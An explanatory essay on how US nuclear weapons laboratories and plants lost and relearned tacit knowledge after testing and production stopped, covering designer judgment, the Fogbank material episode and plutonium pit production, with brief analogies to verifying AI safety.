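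Gusterson found much the same at Livermore. In his account, tests established who had authority in the laboratory as well as which designs worked, and a designer's standing rested partly on having predicted the outcome of a real explosion. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), McNamara reports a similar point from a senior designer at Los Alamos. He told her that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapon designers had never needed an equivalent because the tests had served that purpose. He asked "who certifies the experts" now that testing had stopped, and who would certify their replacements.

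In the first years without tests, Los Alamos also lost staff, going from about 15,600 employees in 1993 to fewer than 12,500 in 1995. From 1993 to 1996 it hired about 115 scientists and engineers, while more than 400 left. One geophysicist remembered people saying they would never be able to sell their houses. The end of the Cold War would have caused much of this even if testing had continued, because the government had also canceled its orders for new weapons. Management may have caused some of the later damage. In 2011 Gusterson wrote that morale at Los Alamos was the worst in its history. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011), a news summary of his article, says he blamed government policy and poor management.

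The laboratories tried three ways of preserving what the older staff knew. They collected drawings, reports and the input files for old simulations. They interviewed experts. Sandia, which does much of the engineering, also videotaped groups of experts discussing past projects and made the recordings searchable. Finally, the laboratories set up courses. In the late 1990s designers at Los Alamos started TITANS, a two-year classified program for new designers that ended with a thesis and an oral defense in front of senior designers. A similar program at Sandia lasted a year and trained about a dozen junior engineers.

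None of the laboratories fully committed to this work, and some of the experts had trouble getting money for it. People disagreed about whether stewardship needed the old skills. Critics suspected that the training was a way around the test ban, and a series of security scandals made a large electronic archive of weapon designs look dangerous. But according to *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, the main reason the laboratories didn't fully commit was that most staff cared more about the weapons they had to certify that year than about what somebody might need to know later.

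McNamara doubted that a larger archive would have solved the problem. A memo written during preparations for a test made sense to the people doing that work, but later readers lack the experience needed to understand it. She watched one retired scientist spend hours adding notes to data from a test in the 1980s, because somebody who had never worked on a test might not know to allow for the many things that could affect the data's quality. "This is all in my head," he told her. His notes were presumably useful, which suggests that an expert can write down a good deal of this kind of knowledge if somebody asks in time, although he had to know which details a stranger would miss.

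TITANS may have passed on more, since the students worked with experienced designers and had to defend their conclusions to them. Lecturers mixed technical lessons with stories of failed tests and of ideas that had worked when everyone expected them to fail, which could at least teach a young designer that confident people had been wrong. Gusterson also thought Livermore had found new forms of apprenticeship, built around the stewardship program's experiments and simulations. Senior managers told him these would develop and test designers' judgment as nuclear tests once had.

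It is hard to say whether the new apprenticeship produces equally good judgment. Newcomers can now predict the result of a laser experiment and find out whether they were right, which gives them practice in distrusting a code. But they cannot check a prediction about a complete warhead this way. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a code is like a drunk driver, wrongly sure that their judgment is excellent. If so, the designers with the weakest judgment may not realize it.

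### Knowledge spread across many specialties

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied to MacKenzie and Spinardi in 2007 that they had paid too much attention to designers. The knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is spread across many specialties, so losing some of the designers' tacit knowledge does not mean losing the whole capability.

The way Los Alamos ran its tests supports him. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* describes how a complicated test could cost tens of millions of dollars and involve hundreds of people, including machinists, radiochemists, geologists, drillers and crane operators. McNamara was confident that no single person had ever understood everything about conducting one. Many of these people had skills that other industries also used, and could keep using them after 1992.

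Sims's reply is less reassuring than it first appears, because he argued that coordination between the specialties is itself a skill. The test program had given people regular practice in it. When the program ended, they needed another project that made them depend on one another.

He thought the stewardship program had supplied some of this. Surveillance of old warheads also created new expertise, because nobody had previously needed to know so much about how weapons age. Counting only people with test experience therefore exaggerates the overall loss. But the new expertise can't necessarily replace the old. Someone may know exactly how a part has changed after forty years and still need a code or a designer to predict how the change would affect the explosion.

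Sims's other main example was the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a project to design new warheads that the laboratories could certify without testing. It gave designers and engineers a reason to bargain over a whole weapon again, and in his view they relearned how to compromise.

Sims disagrees with MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly about how much work is enough to keep the knowledge alive. He too expected uninvention if all work on nuclear weapons stopped, which is the situation they were describing when they used that word. They also thought that an accidental loss of much tacit knowledge was plausible even if countries kept their weapons, but Sims showed that maintaining weapons can preserve more of it than they had expected. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, starts from the same idea but with the opposite aim. He counts the erosion of tacit knowledge, along with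 the loss of materials and institutions, among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

McNamara reached a similar conclusion to Sims. Nearly fifteen years after the last test, many of the most experienced people had left, but the weapons programs seemed remarkably healthy and nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American deterrent. She thought a shared sense of mission had held the laboratories together and mattered more than any archive. Sims and McNamara both had inside knowledge of the laboratories that outsiders could not get. But Sims worked at Los Alamos and Sandia issued McNamara's paper, so neither account was fully independent. Most of their evidence concerns whether the community survived and stayed confident, which is easier to observe than whether its technical judgments were right.

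### Practicing design again

Sandia had tried a practice project in the 1990s, when its engineers planned a flight test of a bomb guidance system. Managers described it as an exercise to maintain its designers' skills. Critics accused the laboratory of evading congressional limits on design work, and the project was over by the end of 1998. Any exercise realistic enough to train weapon designers is open to the same accusation, because it looks very much like designing a weapon.

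Congress set up the Reliable Replacement Warhead program in 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads*, the program's goals came to include safety, ease of manufacture, lower cost and less need for testing. Such goals can conflict, so the designers had to make the kind of compromises Sims described. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories and plants, supported the program partly because it feared that many small changes made during life extension programs would gradually reduce confidence in the old warheads. A new design could have wider margins for error.

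The government chose a winning design in March 2007, but Congress soon cut off funding and the Obama administration dropped the project in 2009. Critics had never accepted the case for it. In *The Myth of Nuclear Modernization and the Ikea Bomb*, the Federation of American Scientists said the new warhead would be no more reliable than existing ones. Three government departments had warned in 2007 that delay could force a return to testing. A writer for the Arms Control Association replied that the laboratories themselves expected the pits, the plutonium cores of the warheads, to last at least 85 years.

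The project was probably useful as practice, even if the critics were right about the warhead. But people learn most from practice when they find out how their decisions turned out. The laboratories never built this warhead, so the teams did not learn whether their compromises were good or whether the factories could have made it as expected.

In late 2015 Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, explicitly to give staff practice in every stage of producing a weapon, from first concept to manufacture, and to pass experience from one generation to the next. Designers have since gained real projects to work on too. Livermore is developing the W87-1, a warhead for a new land-based missile, and Los Alamos is working on the W93 for submarines. Both laboratories intend to certify their warheads without a nuclear test and are staying close to designs that the United States has tested.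 This reduces their reliance on untested judgment, but it also gives designers less practice in the kind of departure from a known design that caused Livermore's first tests to fail.

These projects came late for anyone who hoped to learn from people with test experience. Someone who joined a laboratory at 28 and had completed ten years of training by the last test would be about 72 in 2026. The shortage was already visible in 2000 among the physicists who measured explosions in Nevada. The average age in their division was 49, and most members of one of its groups had retired within four years. Some of today's senior designers learned from people who had worked on tests, but they now have to train others without having seen their own predictions checked by a nuclear test.

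### Can anyone tell whether it has worked?

The designers Gusterson met on a later visit to Livermore were confident in the stockpile. They pointed out that the codes agreed with the new experiments and that the designers largely agreed with one another. When he saw a large banner at the National Ignition Facility announcing that stockpile stewardship was working, he wondered how anybody knew that it was.

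Agreement among designers is some evidence, but weaker than it seems, because designers who learned from the same teachers and use related codes may make the same mistakes. The laboratories' interests have also changed. Before 1992 they had reason to say that judgment without tests was unreliable, but afterward their budget depended on being able to manage without tests. Gusterson was struck that Livermore had built a consensus for each position within about a decade. The laboratories' own confidence therefore cannot settle the question, though this does not show that either position was wrong.

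The National Ignition Facility provides a partial check on the codes. Its scientists use a laser to cause nuclear fusion in small amounts of fuel, and its director had predicted that by late 2012 they would get more energy out than the laser put in. That year, the Energy Department reported that the experiments were producing less energy than the codes had predicted. The facility did not reach its goal until December 2022. The scientists could see the shortfall and keep working on it because each experiment had a clear result. Success with a laser target cannot certify the warheads in the stockpile, but the delay shows that people with excellent computers and well-established physics could misjudge progress on a closely related problem by about ten years.

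A nuclear test would be a more direct check. In 2024 Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Trump, argued that the United States should test new warheads and not rely on computer models alone. On October 30, 2025, Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, giving as his reason that those countries were testing. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied. The dispute was mostly about what rivals were doing, and it revealed little about whether American designers could still vouch for their warheads.

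A single test would not answer that question either. Even in the Cold War, the laboratories never tested any one design often enough to calculate its reliability. Military planners trusted the designers for their long record of making different weapons that worked. One successful explosion would show only that one device had worked, and several models could still explain the result. A failure would be more informative because it would prove that somebody's judgment had been wrong.

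The laboratories would also have to relearn how to test. In the late 1990s, a senior engineer at Los Alamos worried that younger colleagues with no experience in Nevada might be unable to carry out a test if a president ordered one. Reading the results also takes skill, as the retired scientist's notes suggest. An organization that stops checking its judgment for long enough may therefore lose some of its ability to resume.

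After 34 years without a nuclear test, there is good evidence that the laboratories have kept a working community of designers and engineers, but almost no evidence about whether their judgment is as good as their predecessors'. Some of Gusterson's colleagues told him this might not matter, because what counts is whether people believe the weapons work. That may be true of deterrence, as long as nobody uses the weapons, but a mistaken belief that an everyday AI system was safe could do harm as soon as people relied on it.

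## Fogbank, a warhead material that had to be learned again

Designers who cannot run nuclear tests may not notice that their judgment has slipped, but factory workers usually notice lost knowledge sooner because their product fails. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead on the Navy's submarine missiles. The United States stopped making Fogbank around 1990. In the 2000s, NNSA, the agency that runs the weapons plants, tried to make it again using a process rebuilt from old records, but the result was unusable.

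### From closure to Code Blue

The Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank from 1975 to 1989, according to *The Fog of War*, a 2009 Washington Examiner essay. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the Fogbank facility, since nobody was yet planning to refurbish the W76. It left only a pilot plant with a few machines, which could make small amounts for testing.

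In 2000 NNSA settled on a life extension program that would keep the W76 in service until at least 2040. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report on the refurbishment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, shows that NNSA listed Fogbank among the program's highest risks at the start. NNSA had kept few records of production in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The essay instead presents the problem as a surprise, which engineers discovered when they opened the old warheads and found a substance they had no idea how to copy.

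NNSA therefore planned to build a new production facility early, so that staff would have time to relearn the process before they needed large quantities. Staff would practice in the pilot plant during construction, and NNSA would also work on a substitute that was easier to make. It judged that two years of trial production would be enough and scheduled the new facility to open in March 2005. The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007.

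The facility opened about a year late, which left half the planned time for relearning. In March 2007 staff found problems in the final batches. NNSA declared a "Code Blue," which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and plants, but they still missed the September deadline. Successful production began in the spring of 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009). NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead that September, a year late, and finished the program about ten years later.

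### An impurity nobody had noticed

Los Alamos, which had designed the W76, explained the failure in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained," a two-page article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes the main points. Most of the people who had run the original process were no longer available, so their successors reconstructed it from historical records. They also needed a new facility that met modern health and safety rules. The material they made there failed because it was purer than the old Fogbank, which had contained an impurity it needed to work as intended.

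The original makers left the impurity in by accident, because their cleaning did not remove all of it. A later stage of production depended on it, but they had never tested for it, controlled it or written it down as a requirement. Modern cleaning removed more of it. Engineers spent months trying to find out why their material performed poorly, according to MSDN Magazine (2016), which told the story as a warning to programmers. Once they found the cause, they worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added that amount and began to monitor it.

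The first makers, then, had not known why their process worked, which is a harder problem than a lost document or a retired expert. The retired workers could have described how they cleaned the material, and someone comparing their routine with the new one might have become suspicious. But the workers could not have told their successors that the impurity mattered. Fuller records would have revealed the impurity only if they had included a measurement that nobody then had a reason to make.

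Collins's laser builders did not know which features mattered either, but a newcomer could visit a working laboratory and copy everything. A visitor to Y-12 in the 1980s could presumably have done the same. After the government dismantled the old facility, no working example remained, and the safety rules would not have allowed an exact copy anyway.

Nobody had ever had this knowledge, so it is a little misleading to call it lost. The country had lost the working conditions that made the knowledge unnecessary, and even those had not been completely reliable. The new team ran into production failures like some that the original makers had noted, so the earlier workers had probably met the same problem without finding its cause. By the end, the new team understood the material better than the people who had invented the process.

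The new batches did not work, but staff discovered this before any of the material went into a refurbished warhead. If the purer material had passed every available test and behaved differently only in a nuclear explosion, nobody could have found out. AI developers could face a similar problem. A training method may keep a model honest partly because of an unidentified feature of the data, and a later team could remove that feature while cleaning up the data. They would notice only if they had a test that the changed model failed.

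This account calls for some caution because it comes from one of the laboratories involved, and outsiders cannot check it because the material and the process are secret. Still, the laboratory had little to gain from admitting that earlier staff had not understood their own process.

### What it cost

GAO put the overrun at $69 million and the delay at one year or more. About $22 million went to solving the production problems and $23 million to developing the substitute. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on standby in fiscal year 2008 while it had no refurbished W76s to put together. Part of that money went to keeping its technicians from losing their skills while NNSA worked to recover the ability to make Fogbank.

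A larger figure of $92 million also circulates. It seems to come from the Washington Examiner essay, which says that NNSA invested $23 million in an alternative and then spent "an additional $69 million" before it succeeded. But the $69 million already includes the $23 million, so adding the two counts the alternative twice. The essay also says Code Blue started in September 2007, but GAO describes Code Blue as an attempt to meet a deadline that month.

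The cost of the new facility is less certain. Godsberg (2009), in *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*, noticed that a Knoxville newspaper had reported $50 million and the *Washington Post* $23 million. GAO's figure for the substitute is also $23 million, so the *Post* may have confused the two costs.

GAO's breakdown of the $69 million overrun does not list the trial production that NNSA had always planned to pay for, or the new facility. Making Fogbank again therefore cost more than $69 million in total, though the country would have needed a new building even if every retired expert had come back to work. The overrun added a little over 2% to the W76 refurbishment, which NNSA estimated at $2.9 billion in fiscal year 2008.

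The delay also affected the Navy, which had planned to start putting refurbished warheads on submarines in April 2008. While it waited, it had to replace aging parts in the old warheads. To catch up, NNSA planned to produce more warheads each year than it originally intended, which left less room for further mistakes.

### A good plan that NNSA did not carry out

GAO noted that records were missing and staff had left, but it blamed the overrun mainly on management. In its view, NNSA had understood the risk and chosen sensible precautions, and might have avoided the delay by following them.

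The construction schedule had no allowance for problems. NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety guidelines applied, and late in the project NNSA imposed stricter ones, so the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes and bad weather. The W76 program manager had no authority over the construction, although the plan depended on its finishing on time. When the opening date passed, the manager took the matter to headquarters, which did not resolve it.

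The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when the money ran out because NNSA had moved funds to other programs, including the refurbishment of the W87 warhead and the B61 bomb. NNSA funded more work from 2004, when it saw that the new facility would be late. Staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected product quality, but they did less of this work than NNSA had planned.

NNSA had also considered a substitute in 2000 and dropped it, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. In its own review of the W87 refurbishment, which had run about two years late, NNSA warned against this kind of "we did it before so we can do it again" reasoning. But it also had better reasons for dropping the substitute. Los Alamos's simulations could not yet show that the substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred a material that had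 been through nuclear tests. The simulations had improved by the time NNSA returned to the idea in March 2007. GAO's complaint that NNSA should have continued the research is reasonable, but an earlier effort might not have satisfied the Navy.

GAO's strongest evidence is that the new facility and the first refurbished warhead were both late, the facility by about a year and the warhead by a year. NNSA's record elsewhere also makes poor management a believable cause. In its later notes on the case, GAO closed its recommendation for realistic schedules as "not implemented" and said the same problem persisted in several newer warhead programs. GAO (2025) found that a uranium processing plant under construction at Y-12 was nearly $4 billion over cost and eight years behind schedule.

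NNSA also failed to produce a material it had never made before. In the B61 refurbishment, which GAO examined alongside the W76, NNSA tried to develop a better version of one material in the bomb. The attempt added $11 million to the cost, and NNSA could not produce the material. It met its schedule partly because the military dropped the requirement behind the change, which allowed NNSA to reuse the old material from dismantled bombs. The failed Fogbank batches therefore don't prove on their own that knowledge had been lost, because producing an unfamiliar material on a tight schedule is difficult anyway.

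There are two reasons to think GAO gave lost know-how too little weight. First, Congress had asked it to judge how well two agencies managed their programs, so it was looking for management failures. Second, some of the failures it found also involved lost know-how, because Y-12 was out of practice at building plants as well as at making Fogbank. The Fogbank facility was Y-12's first new manufacturing plant in thirty years. GAO said that the lack of recent experience in managing construction and applying safety guidelines had made problems more likely, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments.

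More work in the pilot plant also might not have exposed the impurity. The plant was left over from the old production line. If its staff still cleaned the material the old way, their samples may have contained enough of the impurity to work, and the problem would have appeared only in the new facility.

### NNSA's denial and the argument over new warheads

In August 2009 NNSA issued a list of questions and answers, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It said it had faced the challenges anyone should expect when starting to produce something technically complex, but conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had "further complicated the task."

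This denial is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier position. In December 2008 a senior NNSA official wrote to GAO that the agency generally agreed with its report, and admitted that funding priorities had kept one weapon program from fully carrying out its plan for reducing risk. But the denial is defensible if "recipe" means the written procedure. Los Alamos staff found enough in the records to reconstruct a process, then discovered that it did not give the old result in a modern plant. NNSA may therefore have been right that the instructions survived, even though GAO was right that knowledge of how to make Fogbank had been lost.

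NNSA also said several times that the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than" the original. It may well be more consistent, since its makers now control something their predecessors left to chance, but nobody outside the program can check this. The Navy had wanted Fogbank because of its test record, which comes from material made in the old plant, and nobody has tested the new batches in a nuclear explosion.

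Fogbank had by then become part of the argument over whether to build new warheads. In March 2007, NNSA's head, Thomas D'Agostino, told senators that with the proposed Reliable Replacement Warhead, the agency would no longer need to be able to make Fogbank (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *FOGBANK*, 2008). His reasons were the cost of running the facility and the danger to workers, which would have applied even if nobody had forgotten how to make the material. But Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says that people also cited the loss of skilled staff and changes in materials to argue that refurbishment could not work for long and new designs were therefore needed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suspected Senator Jon Kyl of looking for ways to use the episode to promote "new weapons, new facilities."

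These groups opposed new warheads and had their own reasons to play down the problem. The Center argued that poor planning and incompetent management had contributed at least as much as the lack of trained staff, but it relied on GAO's report, so its opinion does not independently support GAO's. Nuclear Watch New Mexico concluded that NNSA had only needed to give Fogbank some emphasis. This understates the difficulty, because NNSA gave it great emphasis during Code Blue and still missed the deadline by a year.

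Fogbank probably did not cause the delay that still had the Navy waiting for refurbished warheads in the spring of 2009, although some reports suggested it was again responsible. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, thought NNSA had managed Fogbank badly but traced the new problem to the warhead's arming and firing system. NNSA gave the same explanation and said the fault had not put deliveries behind their revised schedule.

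### How much of the delay came from lost know-how

If the new facility opened around March 2006 and was producing good material by the spring of 2008, relearning took roughly two years of work there, almost exactly what NNSA had allowed. Had the facility opened on time and the work gone at the same pace, usable Fogbank would have been ready around the spring of 2007, a few months before the first warhead was due. This estimate suggests that the missing know-how made two years of trial production necessary, and that NNSA missed its deadline because the facility opened late. It may make NNSA's original schedule look more realistic than it was, because Code Blue brought in help that the staff might not have received without a crisis.

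The $69 million overrun is harder to divide between missing knowledge and management. About a third of it, $22 million, went to solving the production problems, and that is the closest estimate of what the new team's missing knowledge cost. But NNSA would not have needed the standby at Pantex or the late rush for a substitute if the March 2007 batches had been good. Counting those consequences, one could attribute the whole overrun to missing knowledge, but it would be just as fair to attribute most of it to management, since NNSA had been warned and had not protected the time it needed.

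People had once known only part of the missing knowledge. Experienced staff would surely have saved the new team some mistakes, and might have recognized bad batches earlier. But they could not have explained the impurity, which seems to have been the main obstacle in the final year. Keeping the old facility running would have avoided the problem even though nobody understood it, but only until a supplier, cleaning method or safety rule changed.

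## Restarting plutonium pit production after Rocky Flats

The United States began trying to make plutonium pits again in 1993 and is still far from the rate that Congress requires, whereas Y-12's staff needed about two years of trial production to make Fogbank again. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a pit as a hollow sphere of plutonium that explosives compress inside a warhead to cause the nuclear explosion. NNSA now expects to spend $23.5 billion on one building for pit production, more than 300 times the Fogbank overrun. Lost knowledge explains some of that cost, but other causes probably explain most of it.

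### From thousands of pits to 31

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made thousands of pits between 1952 and 1989. The FBI raided it in 1989, and production never resumed. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) calls this a forced closure. The government had decided it could do without Fogbank for a while, but it lost its only large pit factory before it had arranged another.

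*The Pit Production Story* (Kautz, Mann and colleagues, 2003) recounts how the government turned in 1993 to Los Alamos, which had made the first pits during the war and continued until Rocky Flats took over in 1952. Los Alamos already had some of the skills, since staff at PF-4, its plutonium building, which had opened in 1978 as a research center, made small numbers of pits for research. Even so, it took fourteen years, until 2007, to put a new pit into the stockpile.

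Between 2007 and 2011, Los Alamos made 31 pits for the W88, a warhead carried on submarine missiles. It never made more than 11 in a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production Options for Congress*. The fourteen years are a poor measure of how long relearning takes, because the Cold War had just ended and the government had canceled its orders for new weapons, so nobody was in a hurry for pits.

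The W88 run showed that Los Alamos could make pits that NNSA would accept, but the laboratory did not keep up the practice. In 2011 staff mishandled plutonium rods while arranging them for a photograph. After this near miss, several specialists who guard against accidental chain reactions resigned, and PF-4 shut down for years. Spaulding and Asplund also think Los Alamos was not committed enough to maintaining the production capability the government authorized in the 1990s. The laboratory did not deliver another pit for the stockpile until 2024, so the country has had two long gaps in production since 1989.

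### The requirement for 80 pits a year

A law passed in 2014 required NNSA to make at least 10 pits for the stockpile in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether NNSA had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to say, because the numbers are secret.

In 2018 NNSA adopted a plan to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Congress made the total of 80 a legal requirement in 2019 (Liang, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, 2026), with a deadline of 2030. GAO reported in January 2023 that by 2022 officials were telling Congress they could not meet the deadline.

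In late 2024 NNSA accepted the first new pit for the W87-1, Livermore's new warhead for land-based missiles, certifying it for use in a weapon. Without nuclear tests, certification depends on the designers' judgment as well as the skill of the people who made the pit.

NNSA gave the first W87-1 pit priority through late 2024. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) cites this as one reason the installation of equipment for regular production fell behind. The first pit showed that a skilled team could make one good pit, but making 30 a year also takes more machines, more trained people and a building where one breakdown does not stop the work.

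| Period | Site | Pits for the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–1989 | Rocky Flats | Thousands |
| 1990–2006 | None | None |
| 2007–2011 | Los Alamos | 31, with at most 11 in a year |
| 2012–2023 | None | None |
| Since 2024 | Los Alamos | First W87-1 pit in 2024; later numbers are secret |
| Planned by December 2028 | Los Alamos | 30 a year |
| Planned from 2036 | Savannah River | At least 50 a year |

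### The two sites in late 2026

Officials have set several different pit production targets for Los Alamos in the past year. On February 11, 2026, David Beck, who runs NNSA's defense programs, told the agency to reach 60 pits a year there by the end of 2028 and to be able to make 100, according to Liang's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (2026). Two weeks later, GAO described NNSA's working plan, adopted in April 2024, as the fastest path to 30 a year by December 2028.

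In April the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" pit production. Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*, reported that the goals were now 100 pits during this administration and 80 a year by 2030. Since Savannah River will make no pits before 2036, Los Alamos would have to reach 80 a year alone, more than seven times its best year in the W88 run. Wright's statement makes it very unlikely that Los Alamos made the 30 pits the law required in the fiscal year that ended in September.

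Construction at Savannah River is at an early stage. In June 2021 NNSA estimated that the whole project would cost $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion. In February 2026 GAO reported that the main building alone might cost more than $22 billion. NNSA then put $25 billion in its budget request for fiscal year 2027 and called the figure a "budgetary placeholder." In October it set a formal baseline of $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). GAO gave the completion date as September 2035, the latest date in the 2021 range, and officials told GAO that this date might slip.

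Nobody has published a total cost for both sites. In January 2023 GAO added up the costs it could find and got at least $18 billion to $24 billion, about what NNSA now expects to spend on the Savannah River building alone. As of April 2026 NNSA had no estimate of what it will cost to set up and run pit production, although a law required one that met GAO's standards by July 2025. NNSA promised to finish the estimate in December 2026. GAO has also wanted a single master schedule for the program since 2020, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported in February that NNSA had not produced one.

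The Energy Department has also had doubts about the pit program. In August 2025 its deputy secretary, James Danly, ordered an internal review, due by December 9. The department has not released the result, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico has sued to obtain it, as Horwath reported in *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study* (2026).

### How people learn to make pits

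Pit workers handle plutonium inside gloveboxes, sealed steel compartments that they reach into through long, heavy gloves. For Gibson's *Thinking inside the box* (2026), a staff writer at Los Alamos tried an hour of the training. TIME reported that mastering the main skills can take up to four years of training and mentorship.

Los Alamos also trains its own machinists. Its two-year apprenticeship serves the laboratory's workshops in general and accepts only 15 to 20 people every two years, according to Gibson. The most qualified machinists can earn up to $133,000, according to job listings cited by Searchlight New Mexico. When Searchlight reported this, the plant had 345 people who handled plutonium and similar materials, and a separate glovebox program for existing employees had certified ten people.

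These training times make the 2028 targets look difficult. A worker who started in late 2026 and needed the full four years would finish in late 2030. Most of the people who could meet a December 2028 target must therefore be in training already, and they have to stay. NNSA is also building a new entrance to the plutonium area for 800 additional employees, so experienced staff will be teaching many newcomers while trying to raise output.

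The whole weapons complex has had trouble keeping staff. GAO found that turnover rose faster among NNSA's contractors than in the federal government as a whole, according to FEDmanager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff*, which also mentions long delays in approving changes to pay and benefits. At an industry conference covered in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023), one speaker hoped mentors would guide new staff through their first five years and pass on the culture managers wanted, "not our bad practices." Apprentices learn bad habits from their teachers along with useful ones, so this is a reasonable worry in a building that closed for years after its own staff mishandled plutonium.

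Los Alamos has also hired people who once worked at Rocky Flats. One of them, Frank Gibbs, stayed at Rocky Flats until it closed in 2005 and returned to Los Alamos in 2018 as a senior leader. He told the laboratory that his experience of making pits was "key," and that his work cleaning up Rocky Flats had helped with removing old equipment from PF-4. The laboratory published this in a tribute to him, so it is weak evidence of how much veterans contributed. But there was little time left to learn from them. Gibbs retired in October 2021, three years before NNSA accepted the first W87-1 pit, and a worker who was 30 when Rocky Flats stopped production would be 67 in 2026.

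Workers at Los Alamos practice by making "development pits," which will not go into the stockpile. One group in the lab's Pit Technologies division helps with the transition from these to regular production. Other groups in the division assemble plutonium for experiments or inspect pits from existing warheads, so some related skills have been in steady use. Development pits are good training because workers can presumably measure each one against the specifications and quickly learn what they did wrong. Warhead designers have had no comparable feedback on a complete weapon since 1992.

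Savannah River has no such history with pits. NNSA plans to turn a warehouse there into a training center, where workers can practice on nonnuclear material with equipment nearly identical to that in the main building. It hopes this will let the site reach full production several years sooner once the main building opens. The plan addresses the mistake NNSA made with Fogbank, when a building was finished late and staff lost the time they needed to learn. But plutonium is hard to work with, and workers who have practiced only on substitutes will still have to learn how it behaves.

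The training center has also had problems. NNSA first expected it to cost $370 million, but the estimate passed $2 billion after NNSA asked for more realistic equipment. The first design subcontractor also performed badly. In August 2025 NNSA dropped some glovebox requirements, which officials said cut the cost significantly. Los Alamos is planning a training center too. In February 2025 NNSA told the contractor there to abandon its first approach because the price was about to exceed the $450 million limit.

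### Where the money goes

The two training centers are the closest the budget comes to showing the cost of relearning. Their highest estimates total roughly $2.5 billion, about a tenth of the cost of the Savannah River building. This total understates the cost of relearning because it leaves out trainees' wages and the development pits, but it also overstates it by including training that any new factory would have to give its first workers, even if Rocky Flats had stayed open.

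Most of the rest pays for buildings and equipment. At Savannah River, NNSA is converting an unfinished 400,000-square-foot nuclear building, left over from an abandoned project to turn plutonium into reactor fuel. At Los Alamos, contractors have to remove old, contaminated equipment from PF-4 and install new gloveboxes while other people are working there. Several projects need the same rooms, and the lower-priority ones have to wait. This is the main reason that replacing the fire alarms, for example, will take 17 months longer than planned.

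Safety rules make all of this expensive, but they cannot explain why the estimates doubled, because NNSA already knew in 2021 that the work would involve plutonium. Some of the expense probably pays for protections that Rocky Flats lacked. The government permanently closed that plant over environmental violations, so its costs are not a fair standard for a modern plant.

Opponents have also used the courts and environmental law. In July 2026 plaintiffs demanded that NNSA release three documents before the public finished commenting on its environmental study of pit production (Coghlan 2026, *Plaintiffs Demand Release of Critical Documents and Extension of Public Comment Period*). This may cause delay later, but so far GAO has not listed lawsuits among the causes of the higher cost at Savannah River.

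The causes GAO does list are mostly changes of plan and poor performance. NNSA changed the Savannah River design so that no single failure could stop production, and it added space for future work. Glovebox makers bid about 40% more than planned. The contractor missed its targets and was slow to place orders. In February 2026 NNSA decided to invite new bids for the contract to run the site, but in August it extended the current contractor's term by a year to avoid disrupting the workforce.

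Los Alamos also changed its plans, with a 2024 strategy that moved the most urgent equipment into one project and less urgent items into another, which grew from 59 items to 113. NNSA officials told GAO that the new list drew on what staff had learned while qualifying their production processes and designing the equipment. To the extent that the list depended on this experience, nobody could have written it before trying to make pits. That part of the change was a cost of relearning, although it appears in the accounts as a change in requirements.

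The people who design and equip the plants have also lost skill. Savannah River had trouble hiring qualified design engineers, and Los Alamos found few qualified companies to make its gloveboxes. NNSA hired a new subcontractor for another project in PF-4 partly because its people had worked in similar nuclear buildings. Y-12 was also out of practice when it started on the Fogbank facility. The country has built so few plutonium facilities that the firms and engineers who know how to build them have had little reason to stay in the business.

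The technology seems to be in better shape. The Savannah River plant depends on 33 technologies that NNSA regards as critical. In August 2022 an outside review rated all of them at 7 or above on the Energy Department's nine-point readiness scale, which is high enough for the department to approve a project's budget. If engineers had forgotten how to make pits, some of these ratings should have been lower. However, the review covered only equipment and processes and did not assess whether enough people could run them.

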